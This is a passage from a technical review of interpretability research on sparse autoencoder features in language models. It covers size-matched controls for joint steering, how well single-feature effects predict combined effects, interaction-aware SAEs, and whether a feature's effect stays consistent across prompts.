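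Random directions are also a weak control. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any direction the model uses, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so adding one may have little effect on later layers. SAE directions come from patterns in real activations, so they are more likely to interfere with the model's computation, and the triples of unrelated features broke more text than random directions of about the same size. If a joint condition does more damage than a random one, the reason may only be that the model uses its directions.

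Gong and colleagues used a stricter control in the attention-head study. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in the damage they caused, the change they made to the model's output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, and the ranking score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. An equivalent test for SAE features would compare the original triple with others that do as much harm, to see what is distinctive about its effect.

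### Amplification and the choice of comparison

Matching the size of the push changes the amplification result much more, and makes the apparent effect of combining features smaller. At a joint strength of +500, 88.9% of procedural answers contained one of the four philosophical nouns. With the philosophy feature alone, none did at +500, but 55.6% did at +1000, where the push is about as large as the joint one.

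| Amplification on Qwen, procedural prompts | Norm ratio | Cosine | Answers with one of the nouns | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature at +500 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0 of 45 | 0.92 |
| Philosophy feature at +1000 | 1.58 | 0.65 | 25 of 45 | 0.39 |
| All three features at +500 | 1.56 | 0.68 | 32 of 36 | 0.35 |

The revision reports both comparisons, with an all-or-nothing gap at equal strength and a 1.6-fold gap at equal size. The difference at equal size is probably too large to be chance. But the text was badly damaged in both size-matched conditions, with none of the joint answers and only 4.4% of the single-feature answers intact. An answer about changing a tyre that keeps repeating phrases about "existence" is weak evidence that the features share a function.

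This result also doesn't fit the simple account of compensation. If any one of the three features were enough to bring in philosophical vocabulary, amplifying the philosophy feature at +500 should have done so, but it had no effect on procedural prompts. The pattern looks more like a threshold that a single feature at +500 doesn't reach.

Most of the joint effect could come from the disclaimer feature, however, with the other two features contributing little. The table doesn't rule this out, because its only single-feature comparison uses the philosophy feature. In the screen of 50 features, steering the disclaimer feature alone at +500 put its own typical nouns in 97.9% of answers across the six prompts, which means at least 23 of the 24 procedural answers. Those nouns may not be the four counted for the joint condition, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Counting those four nouns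 in the disclaimer feature's procedural answers at +500 would test this explanation.

The suppression results have the same gap. A fair test of joint action compares the combined effect of the features with the effect of the strongest one alone, not only with that of the feature that ranked first in the original search. Otherwise, the effect of adding a strong feature to a weak one can be mistaken for joint action.

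### The same tests on Gemma and Llama

On Gemma, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined feature #3997, which produced the we-voice when suppressed, with #13700 and #11444. The three directions are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so their sum has a length of about 1.72, close to √3. A joint strength of 200 therefore shifts the activations by about 345.

When the features were steered together at +200, the loop-and-length rules flagged 21 of 36 procedural answers (58.3%) as broken. They flagged none when #3997 was steered alone at the same strength. The jointly steered answers filled up with words about humans and the model itself. One recipe was for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup", and the tyre instructions became "How to Change a Human-Based Person". In Qwen, the failure appeared under suppression rather than amplification, and invented codes filled the gaps.

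Five random directions at +345 gave a similar norm ratio and cosine, and the rules flagged 2 of 120 answers, or 1.7%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. In one respect this is the strongest of the size-matched results, because it uses general rules chosen for other reasons rather than a detector modelled on the joint answers.

It still compares SAE features with random directions, but the same data allow a better comparison, with #3997 alone. Steering #3997 alone broke 38.9% of procedural answers at +400, slightly more than the joint push, and none at +200. Its rate at +345, the size of the joint push, is probably between these, so joint steering is likely to break more answers than an equal push on a single feature, but by much less than the comparison of 58.3% with 1.7% suggests. Running #3997 alone at +345 would have measured the difference directly.

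At moderate strength, suppressing the features jointly broke no more procedural answers than random directions of matching size. The joint condition at −200, a total push of about 345, broke 2.8% of answers, while random directions at −345 broke 5.0%. At −400 the joint condition broke 44.4% and #3997 alone broke none, but the joint push was also larger, at about 690 compared with 400.

That 0% also depends on the scoring rules. In the first version of the study, the figure for #3997 at −400 was 88.9%, twice the joint rate. That version included a rule that flagged answers with too few different words, which the revision dropped. The change of rule turned 88.9% into 0%, which is a good reason not to rely on either number.

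The first version had no joint experiment on Llama, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledged that it would be the cleanest test because Llama's SAE matches its model. The revision adds this experiment and finds that suppressing features jointly does more damage than suppressing a single feature, but the difference disappears when the two interventions are the same size.

The Llama result removes the main reason to explain joint damage in that model by compensation rather than size, and it makes the Qwen result look less general. Compensation in Llama is still possible, because a single feature steered at equal size is pushed much further along its own direction than in the joint condition, and that may cause a different kind of damage.

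### Two vectors whose sum does something else

Hewitt shows more directly that testing vectors one at a time can fail to predict their joint effect. Besides the vector with four effects at four strengths, Hewitt trained two steering vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer the model towards its own task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers the model towards an unrelated third task.

Chris Olah has used the term "composition as addition" for the principle that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their directions. For example, the direction for feedback plus the direction for informal writing should represent informally written feedback. Joint steering with SAE features relies on this principle. If it held for every direction, adding v₁ and v₂ should produce a mixture of the two tasks or competition between them, but not a third task.

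Competition between outputs could produce this result even if the vectors' effects on the logits were additive. Suppose an ordinary reply has a logit of 0, and replies that perform tasks 1, 2 and 3 each start at −4. The vector v₁ adds 10 to the logit for task 1 and 7 to the logit for task 3. The vector v₂ adds 10 to the logit for task 2 and 7 to the logit for task 3. These logits give the following probabilities.

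| Steering | Ordinary reply | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| v₁ | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| v₂ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

When either vector is active alone, task 3 ranks second, behind a different task each time. When both are active, both vectors promote task 3, and it ranks above both of those tasks. Steering with v₁ alone raises task 3 from 2% to 5% of replies, an increase that a researcher would notice only if they were looking for it.

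As with the four-effect vector, competition is unlikely to explain everything Hewitt found. The illustration matters more for SAE features, because it shows how easily a joint effect can surprise someone. Two accurate labels can each describe a feature's largest effect and omit a smaller effect that both features share. Steering both features then makes the shared effect noticeable, though neither label mentions it.

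Hewitt trained these vectors too, so they don't show how common such pairs are among SAE features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen triple could be a natural example, since no one would expect a recipe full of invented codes from either philosophy or wonder. But nobody has shown that the result is a coherent new behaviour. The Qwen sum mostly breaks the model's answers, whereas Hewitt's sum steers the model towards a recognisable task.

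### When more features make little difference

In some experiments, steering several features at once has helped much less. In one attempt to build an Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a search found 19 features whose top-activating contexts clearly concerned the tower. Steering with two of them, or with eight spread over four middle layers, worked only marginally better than steering with the best one. The answers were a little more fluent and followed instructions a little better, but mentioned the tower slightly less.

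An automatic search had tuned the steering strengths for these combinations, so the comparison is between good settings rather than pushes of equal size. The score was noisy, and with eight strengths to adjust, the search may have missed a better combination. If the result is right, it is what we would expect from amplifying redundant features, since one good feature already produces the concept and the others repeat it. The result would then be compatible with compensation, but it would count against the idea that testing features jointly will usually reveal large effects that single tests missed.

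In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested suppression on the same task that Gong and colleagues used. Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 of GPT-2 small and found, for each of 16 names, at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the correct answer. Removing one such feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct and hardly changed it on other prompts.

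Removing fifteen name features at once lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways and that the SAE captures only part of a distributed code. The fifteen features accounted for 31% of the variance in the model's state at that point, so other features could have carried the name.

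However, the joint result is close to what the single-feature results predict if nothing compensates for the removed features. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so removing all ten takes away about one relevant feature on ten-sixteenths of the prompts and none on the rest. If the names are equally common, the average margin should fall by 0.67 × 10/16, or about 0.42, and it fell by 0.39. Removing five more features made no further difference, which might indicate redundancy or might only mean that those five matter less.

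The accuracy figure is even less informative. Because the margin averages 3.71, it can fall by 0.4 on most prompts and still leave the model strongly preferring the right name. To test for compensation, a researcher would have to remove several features that all support the same name and check whether the margin falls by more than the sum of the drops from removing each feature alone.

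## How well individual effects predict combined effects

The joint steering experiments used only one set of features per model, so they can't show how often features combine in unexpected ways. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied, across thousands of prompts, whether adding the effects of individual features predicts the effect of any combination of them.

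### Keeping and removing features

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues take the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They keep a random subset of the 16, subtract what the others contribute to the residual stream, and run the later layers on the result. The rest of the state stays the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features leaves the model unchanged.

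They then measure a single number for each behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, it is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The other behaviours are copying a repeated name, choosing a pronoun in a biography, recalling a fact, comparing two numbers, and the task about Mary and John from earlier work on backup heads.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sample 384 for each prompt. They fit an additive model to 256 of these and test its predictions on the other 128. The model has a constant and one number for each feature's effect. They then add a number for each of the 120 pairs of features and repeat the test.

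### Why a linear decoder is not enough

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argued that features are interpretable only if people can understand them separately. They called this property "independent additivity" and noted that it follows immediately from a linear decoder. They added that a researcher who steers with one such feature can understand the effect without understanding the others.

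But even with a linear decoder, the nonlinear layers that follow can make one feature's effect depend on another. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

ReLU(1 − a − b)

where a is 1 if feature A is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same for feature B. The neuron is active only when both features are absent. If it switches off some behaviour, that behaviour survives as long as either feature is present.

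Features often share neurons. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examined a small story-writing model with a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but covers several layers at once. On average, the feature with the largest influence on a neuron supplied only 30% of the neuron's total input from features, ignoring signs. Features that share a ReLU neuron interact when removing them takes the neuron across its threshold. If the neuron stays above the threshold, it simply adds its inputs, and the features don't interact through it.

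### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues measure the failure of addition with the additivity residual:

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best additive fit) / (variance of the behaviour across subsets)

If SAR₁ is 0.05, individual effects explain 95% of the variation and interactions account for the remaining 5%. SAR₂ is the share of variation still unexplained after adding the effects of pairs.

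In the example of features A and B, the behaviour is 1 if either feature is present and 0 if neither is.

| Features kept | Behaviour | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The behaviour has a mean of 3/4 and a variance of 3/16. Every squared error is 1/16, so the residual is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3 of the variance.

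The theorem in the study connects this residual to interactions. For features i and j, the interaction is

Iᵢⱼ = g(both) − g(i only) − g(j only) + g(neither)

where g is the behaviour, and the value is an average over random choices of which other features to keep. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, then

SAR₁ = (Σ Iᵢⱼ²/16 + Σ Iᵢⱼₖ²/64 + …) / variance

The first sum covers all pairs, the second covers all triples, and so on. In the example, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which contributes 1/16.

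To see why this works, write u = +1 for a feature that is present and u = −1 for one that is absent. The example becomes

g = 3/4 + u₁/4 + u₂/4 − u₁u₂/4

When a separate coin flip decides whether each feature is present, u₁, u₂ and u₁u₂ are uncorrelated, so each of the last three terms contributes 1/16 to the variance. An additive model can reproduce the u₁ and u₂ terms but not the u₁u₂ term. The same argument works for any number of features, since any behaviour that depends only on which features are present can be written as a weighted sum of such products.

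If there are three features instead of two, and any one of them is enough to produce the effect, the residual is 4/7. Including pairwise interactions reduces it to 1/7, which is due to the three-way interaction.

### How additive the removals were

The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Any curvature in the later layers would produce a positive residual, so its size is more informative than its sign. In the main comparison, which used 1,000 prompts for each of six behaviours in three models, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Individual effects therefore explained at least 91% of the variation on a typical prompt.

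These figures come from layers well past the middle of each model. The residuals were larger in early layers, as these medians show.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layers 9 and 29 | Mistral-7B, layers 8 and 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layers 8 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.112, 0.012 | 0.177, 0.020 | 0.200, 0.256 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.172, 0.076 | 0.266, 0.055 | 0.282, 0.092 |
| Mary-and-John task | 0.226, 0.073 | 0.127, 0.015 | 0.215, 0.177 |

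Much of the decline is probably because states near the end of the model have fewer nonlinear steps ahead of them. Llama's copying result suggests that later states are not always better.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether effects add better for SAE features than for other ways of dividing up the same contributions. For each prompt, they replaced the 16 features' contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same total. The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. On number comparison in Mistral, they were nearly equal, at 0.065 for the features and 0.066 for the mixtures.

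This is evidence in favour of SAE features as units, but it could arise either because the features have separate effects or because one of the 16 matters far more than the rest. A behaviour that depends on one feature is always additive, because that feature has nothing to interact with. Mixing the features would spread that one feature's contribution over many units and create interactions between them.

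Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured behaviour, rose on average from 0.978 to 0.996. Pairwise terms also helped more than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms, so the gain didn't come just from fitting more parameters.

The errors look more important when the goal is to predict whether removing a group of features strengthens or weakens the behaviour. Across the 18 settings, the additive model predicted the wrong direction for an average of 9.0% of test subsets, compared with 5.1% for the model with pairs. Many of these mistakes may involve changes close to zero.

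### What a small residual can hide

The results support studying features one at a time at these layers. An additive model could not rank combinations of features so well if most features had no predictable effect on their own.

The individual effects in the additive model differ from those a researcher would measure by removing one feature from the intact model. In the example with A and B, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so the sum of the two results predicts that removing both will also change nothing. The additive fit gives each feature an effect of 0.5, because it averages over cases where the other feature is present and cases where it is absent. It correctly predicts that removing both lowers the behaviour by 1. The residual therefore measures how well the best additive model fits, but the usual single-feature test may not find that model.

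The residual can also be low when a few features are completely redundant. Suppose 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to a score independently, and the other two are interchangeable, adding 1 if either is present. The score's variance is 14/4 + 3/16, or about 3.69, of which the interaction contributes 1/16. The residual is therefore 0.017, lower than all but one of the 18 medians. With three interchangeable pairs and ten independent features, the residual is 0.061, even though removing any one of the six paired features alone would leave the score unchanged.

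This invented case shows why a small residual for a whole prompt doesn't establish that the test of any particular feature is reliable, though it isn't evidence that the models contain such pairs. The study also removes only the top 16 features, so it can't show whether any of the others would compensate for them.

Because the residual uses the square of each interaction, it cannot show whether features replace or depend on one another. If a behaviour required both A and B, the interaction would be +1 instead of −1, and the residual would again be 1/3. Removing each feature separately would then make both look essential, and adding their effects would predict twice the damage caused by removing both.

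*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives examples of negative and positive interactions in Llama-3.2-1B, using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs and describe how a layer transforms its input. A feature for words starting with "J" overlaps with a feature for "Jacob", and their interaction is −0.375. The "J" feature also strengthens the effect of a later feature for given names, with an interaction of +0.156. A researcher who tested the "J" feature alone could easily miss either relationship.

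Removals can interact without compensation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed eight sets of three SAE features from a biology model and measured 5,000 effects on other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94.1% of cases and larger in only 0.14%. Compensation of the kind discussed for the Qwen features would make the joint effect larger than the sum, so this result is evidence against such compensation in the biology model. The paper calls the pattern redundancy, a term people use loosely. The result is weak evidence about language models, but it is a good reason to report the direction of interactions as well as their size.

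### Adding steering directions instead

Ma and colleagues found a much less additive response when they steered with several features. They used 16 features that *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) had selected because their activations correlated with correct answers. Each feature is from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, from layer 12 to layer 30. *CorrSteer* sets each steering strength to the feature's average activation on examples the model gets right.

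The test used 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Ma and colleagues steered with 1,024 different combinations of the 16 features and recorded the language model's accuracy under each one. They fitted the predictive models to half the combinations and tested them on the other half.

| Questions | Residual, individual effects | Residual, with pairs | Rank fidelity, individual effects | Rank fidelity, with pairs |
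|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Law | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Individual effects explained only about 36% of the variation in overall accuracy. Adding pairwise effects explained considerably more, but much of the variation remained unexplained. In five of the 14 subjects, including law, the pairwise terms increased the residual error on the test combinations. The best possible pairwise model can't do worse than the best possible additive one, so the extra terms must have fitted noise in the first half of the data.

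The residual for individual effects also depends on the number of features. In a smaller run, it was 0.26 with six features and 0.78 with 16. The second figure is well above the main run's 0.64, so neither should be taken as precise.

*CorrSteer* reports a case in which the effect of the best single feature did not predict the effect of a combination. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, Gemma-2 2B scored 46.6% both without steering and with the best single feature. Steering with one feature per layer raised the score to 73.8%. This doesn't prove that the features interact, because some of the others may have raised the score on their own. But a researcher who tested only the top-ranked feature would have concluded that this kind of steering did not improve refusals.

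### Why the two experiments differ

The obvious explanation is that steering pushes the model harder than removing a feature does. For a small enough push, a smooth model responds almost linearly. Venkatesh and Kurapath write this approximation as

logits after steering ≈ original logits + c·J·v

where v is the steering vector and J describes how sensitive the logits are to small changes in the state. J stays the same for every small push on a given prompt, so the effects of two vectors add. The removal experiments fit this account. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

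*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that its steering vectors, calibrated to make a model perform a task, were much larger than natural changes in activation. However, large vectors can't easily explain the MMLU-Pro result, because *CorrSteer* bases its steering strengths on natural activations, and they range from 0.34 to 1.12. If the decoder directions have length one, even the largest steering vector is about 3% of the average residual stream length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in the assistant version of this model.

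*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost always produces an internal state that no prompt could produce. Subtracting features probably does the same, yet its effects were nearly additive, so such unnatural states also do little to explain why steering effects are not additive.

The combined effect of small pushes may still differ from the sum of their separate effects if the model dampens changes up to a certain size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed the state at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. The effect stayed fairly flat for small changes and then rose more steeply, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Several pushes that each do little could therefore have a noticeable effect together.

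They also found that a mixture of two concept directions has to go slightly further than either direction alone to leave the plateau. Their typical fit implies that an even mixture has to go about 5% further if the two directions are equally effective alone. This difference is too small to suggest that mixtures behave completely differently from single directions. Steering Gemma-2-9B towards both poverty and femininity produced text with both themes, as simple addition would suggest.

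The choice of measurement is probably a larger part of the explanation. The removal experiments measured logits, which can change gradually, while the MMLU-Pro experiment counted correct answers. If the right option trails by 1.5 logits and each of two features raises its logit by 1, neither feature alone corrects the answer, but both together do. Correctness then has a residual of 1/3, even though the effects on the logits add exactly.

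Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps, but it can also cancel the individual effects. A feature that corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten correct ones wrong has no net effect on accuracy, although it may still change the effect of another feature. Many of the chosen features may have little net effect. When Cho and colleagues kept only features that improved Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy on validation questions, they were left with five of 31. If the individual effects are small, modest interactions can account for most of the variation.

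The steering features also act at 16 different layers, so steering at an early layer changes the activations that later steering modifies. All the removals on a given prompt happen at one layer. The difference between the removal residuals, which are below 0.1, and the steering residual of 0.64 therefore doesn't measure how much less additively steering effects combine than removal effects. Measuring logits in the steering experiment, with all 16 features at one layer, would give a fairer comparison.

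The removal results may still not apply to steering. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites earlier work by Lindsey in which removing a feature affected the model's performance much more than doubling its activation. Both interventions change the activation by the same amount, in opposite directions, so even for a single feature, the effect of removal can poorly predict the effect of amplification. The removal experiments also measure effects only on the next token, whereas most label tests evaluate whole passages.

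*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combined steering vectors to give written text several traits at once, and found that the traits became weaker as more vectors were added. With four traits, most methods produced no trace of the desired traits or moved the text away from them. Methods that limited the size of the vectors kept the text more coherent but did not prevent this decline. These experiments did not test SAE labels, but they make it risky to assume that features that pass steering tests individually will also pass when combined.

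### An SAE with interaction terms

Another approach is to include interactions in the SAE itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but give the decoder extra terms for pairs and triples of features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ + Σ fᵢ·fⱼ·dᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢ·fⱼ·fₖ·dᵢⱼₖ

The direction dᵢⱼ contributes only when features i and j are both active. In one example, the features for "star" and "coffee" interact in text about Starbucks. An ordinary SAE would need a separate feature for the company, or would represent it only as the sum of the "star" and "coffee" features. Storing a direction for every pair would take too much space, so PolySAE builds them from a small shared set of directions, which adds about 3% to the size of the SAE for GPT-2.

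Across four language models, PolySAE's features classified text about 8% better on average than those of ordinary SAEs, with similar reconstruction error. When GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 sampled feature pairs on how well they matched a combination of their two concepts, 12% scored above 0.9, so the decoder learns some recognisable combinations.

Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 by adding two features' individual directions (dᵢ + dⱼ) without the interaction direction (dᵢⱼ), so their experiment doesn't test the interaction terms. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline, and across 27 concepts the intended word moved up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases. These results suggest that training with interaction terms gives the individual features better directions.

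PolySAE also wouldn't remove the interactions that Ma and colleagues measured. Its extra terms describe how features combine to form the state at one layer, while the additivity residual also depends on what later layers do with that state. PolySAE would, however, change single-feature steering. Raising fᵢ in its decoder adds dᵢ plus interaction terms that depend on which other features are active, so the feature no longer has one fixed direction to test.

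## Whether a feature does the same thing in different prompts

An ordinary SAE feature always adds the same direction to the residual stream, but the later layers can respond to that direction differently in each prompt. Results from steering on a few prompts generalize only if these differences are small. In the central study, pushing a single Qwen feature to −1000 broke explanations of a car engine but not recipes. The effect of an intervention can also depend on how the task is worded. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites work on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B that improved scores on a standard sentiment test by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another.

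Venkatesh and Kurapath use a linear approximation for small pushes, in which the effect of a push depends on how sensitive the logits are to it. That sensitivity differs between prompts, so the same push can raise a score in one prompt and lower it in another.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used this approximation to predict the effect of removing single features from four combinations of model and SAE. Where removal had any effect, the predicted sign was right in 91–97% of cases. Much of the variation between prompts is therefore systematic.

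Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem for labels with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives the completion "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first in a search based on activations barely changed this probability. Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this removal changed the model's state only a quarter as much as the first. They chose the example after the fact, so it shows only that this can happen.

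### Comparing one feature's effects across contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much a feature's effect varies. They applied it to three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features.

For each feature, they take up to 64 contexts in which it is active. In each context, they replace the model's state with the SAE's reconstruction and record the logits for the next token. They then remove the feature from the reconstruction and record the logits again. The effect is

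Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Both runs use the reconstruction, so the part of the state that the SAE fails to capture can't explain the difference.

Each Δ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. The next step scales each Δ to length one, which leaves a direction v and discards the size of the effect. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the directions from different contexts:

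C = (sum of vᵢ · vₖ over all i ≠ k) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of contexts. There is a quicker way to calculate the same number, because the squared length of the summed directions contains every one of these products plus n products of a direction with itself, each equal to 1:

C = (‖v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / n(n − 1)

The following invented features have four contexts each, and removing them changes only the words shown.

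| Effect of removing the feature | Squared length of the sum | C |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers "apple" in all four contexts | 16 | 1 |
| Lowers "apple" in two and raises it in two | 0 | −0.33 |
| Lowers "apple" in two and "car" in two | 8 | 0.33 |
| Lowers a different word in each | 4 | 0 |

A low score can thus come from quite different patterns. FEGA tests for patterns in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits. If C is at least 0.80, the effects share one direction and are called a ray. If they lie almost entirely on one line, with at least 15% pointing in each direction along it, they are called an axis. If neither fits, FEGA tests for a mixture of up to four groups, each with its own consistent direction.

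If none of these fits, FEGA checks whether 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions can account for at least 90% of the variation. It then subtracts the average direction and looks for a simple pattern in what remains. Features that fail all of these tests go through looser versions, and those that still fail count as diffuse or as having no defined pattern. A feature needs at least eight usable contexts to be classified.

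### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues borrow two terms from programming to explain why some effects might vary more than others. A value-like feature is tied to the same information wherever it appears. For example, a feature for Paris could be relevant to a question about the capital of France, a discussion of European cities or a comparison of tourist destinations, and we might expect steering it to have similar effects in all three.

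A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt provides. For example, a copying feature helps the model output "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so different logits have to change even though the operation is the same.

One study looked for value-like features by searching for those needed to change a city's country without changing its other attributes. In a typical test, swapping in these features from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language or continent it gives for Paris.

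The search for pointer-like features covered four tasks with worked examples in the prompt. In sequence copying, the prompt repeats a string of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time. In the word-content task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words, such as "find" for any list that contains "produce" and "smell". The third task uses made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the fourth is translation, which also depends on vocabulary the model already knows. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and was similarly widespread across the task's prompt templates.

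The table shows how FEGA classified the features with enough usable contexts. "Few dimensions" combines four of its low-dimensional categories, including some that passed only a looser test.

| Features | SAE | Number | No defined pattern | Diffuse | Few dimensions | Ray | Axis or mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | ReLU | 135 | 77.8% | 21.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | TopK | 50 | 58.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
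| | Matryoshka | 54 | 46.3% | 48.1% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 61.7% | 24.1% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| | TopK | 1,167 | 37.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 43.4% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features had effects that formed a ray. Of the 239 pointer-like features, counting a feature once for each task in which it qualified, only 3 did. All 14 sequence-copying features, all 57 translation features, 45 of the 48 word-content features and 117 of the 120 features for made-up rules had diffuse effects or no defined pattern.

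Hoang and colleagues' finding that rays are rare is more reliable than their comparison of value-like and pointer-like features. They conclude that value-like features have more structured effects, but some of that difference may come from the number of contexts. Eight directions always fit in eight dimensions, so a feature with exactly eight contexts would pass the test for few dimensions even if its effects had nothing in common. Pointer-like features were active on nearly every example, so they probably had the full 64 contexts. Value-like features often had few contexts, and 8,750 of the 19,382 originally selected had too little evidence to classify. The totals don't show how many of the low-dimensional labels arose this way.

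### The same push in four models

FEGA removes features where they are active, whereas a steering test usually adds them where they are inactive. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested addition with 300 features in each of four models. Each test added a feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of ordinary Wikipedia text, including passages where the feature was inactive. Duan then calculated the absolute value of the cosine between the effect on the logits in each passage and the feature's average effect.

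| Model | Layers remaining after the push | Average cosine with the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

The ranges cover groups of features that Duan selected for a separate test of whether side effects can be predicted. FEGA's cut-off for a ray corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89, so most features would fall below it, even in Pythia.

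Consistency was much lower in the models with more layers left to process the change. The models also differ in size and SAE type, so we can't tell whether the number of remaining layers is the cause. Strength 1 is a small change in the two larger models, so overly strong steering is unlikely to explain their inconsistency.

### Features that matter without a stable direction

Features with such scattered effects can still matter as a group. Hoang and colleagues removed all the pointer-like features for a task at once, using only prompts that the model normally answered correctly. With the TopK SAE, removing nine features at the final token cut accuracy on the word-content task from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 random sets.

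None of the nine features had effects that formed a ray. FEGA classed five as having no defined pattern, three as diffuse and one as low-dimensional. A set of features can therefore be causally important even if few or none of them have one stable effect.

The targeted removals lowered accuracy more than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but the gap varied widely. On the made-up rules, accuracy was 17.9% after removing 20 targeted features of the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 92.1% for the random sets. On copying with the ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted removal and 98.3% after the random ones.

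Removing the features together doesn't show how much each one contributes. One of the nine word-content features could cause most of the damage, or several could compensate for one another. But four of the five TopK features for copying are also among the nine for word content, which suggests that some of these features have a general role.

### Whether varying effects make a label wrong

A copying feature can do the same job in every prompt and still have an agreement score of zero. Suppose that, in the last row of the invented example above, the word whose logit falls is always the one the model was supposed to copy. The label "copies a word from earlier in the prompt" would be right in all four contexts. But FEGA never uses the correct answer, so it could not distinguish this feature from one that lowered the logits of four irrelevant words.

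To test a label that names a task, a researcher should measure whether the feature affects the correct word in each prompt. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, steering Gemma 1 2B with features for particular tasks and measuring how well the model then predicts the right answers. Most of these features improved performance on exactly one task. The exceptions mainly involved closely related tasks, such as translating different languages into English. A translation feature has to promote different words in different prompts, so it can consistently improve translation even though its effect on the logits varies.

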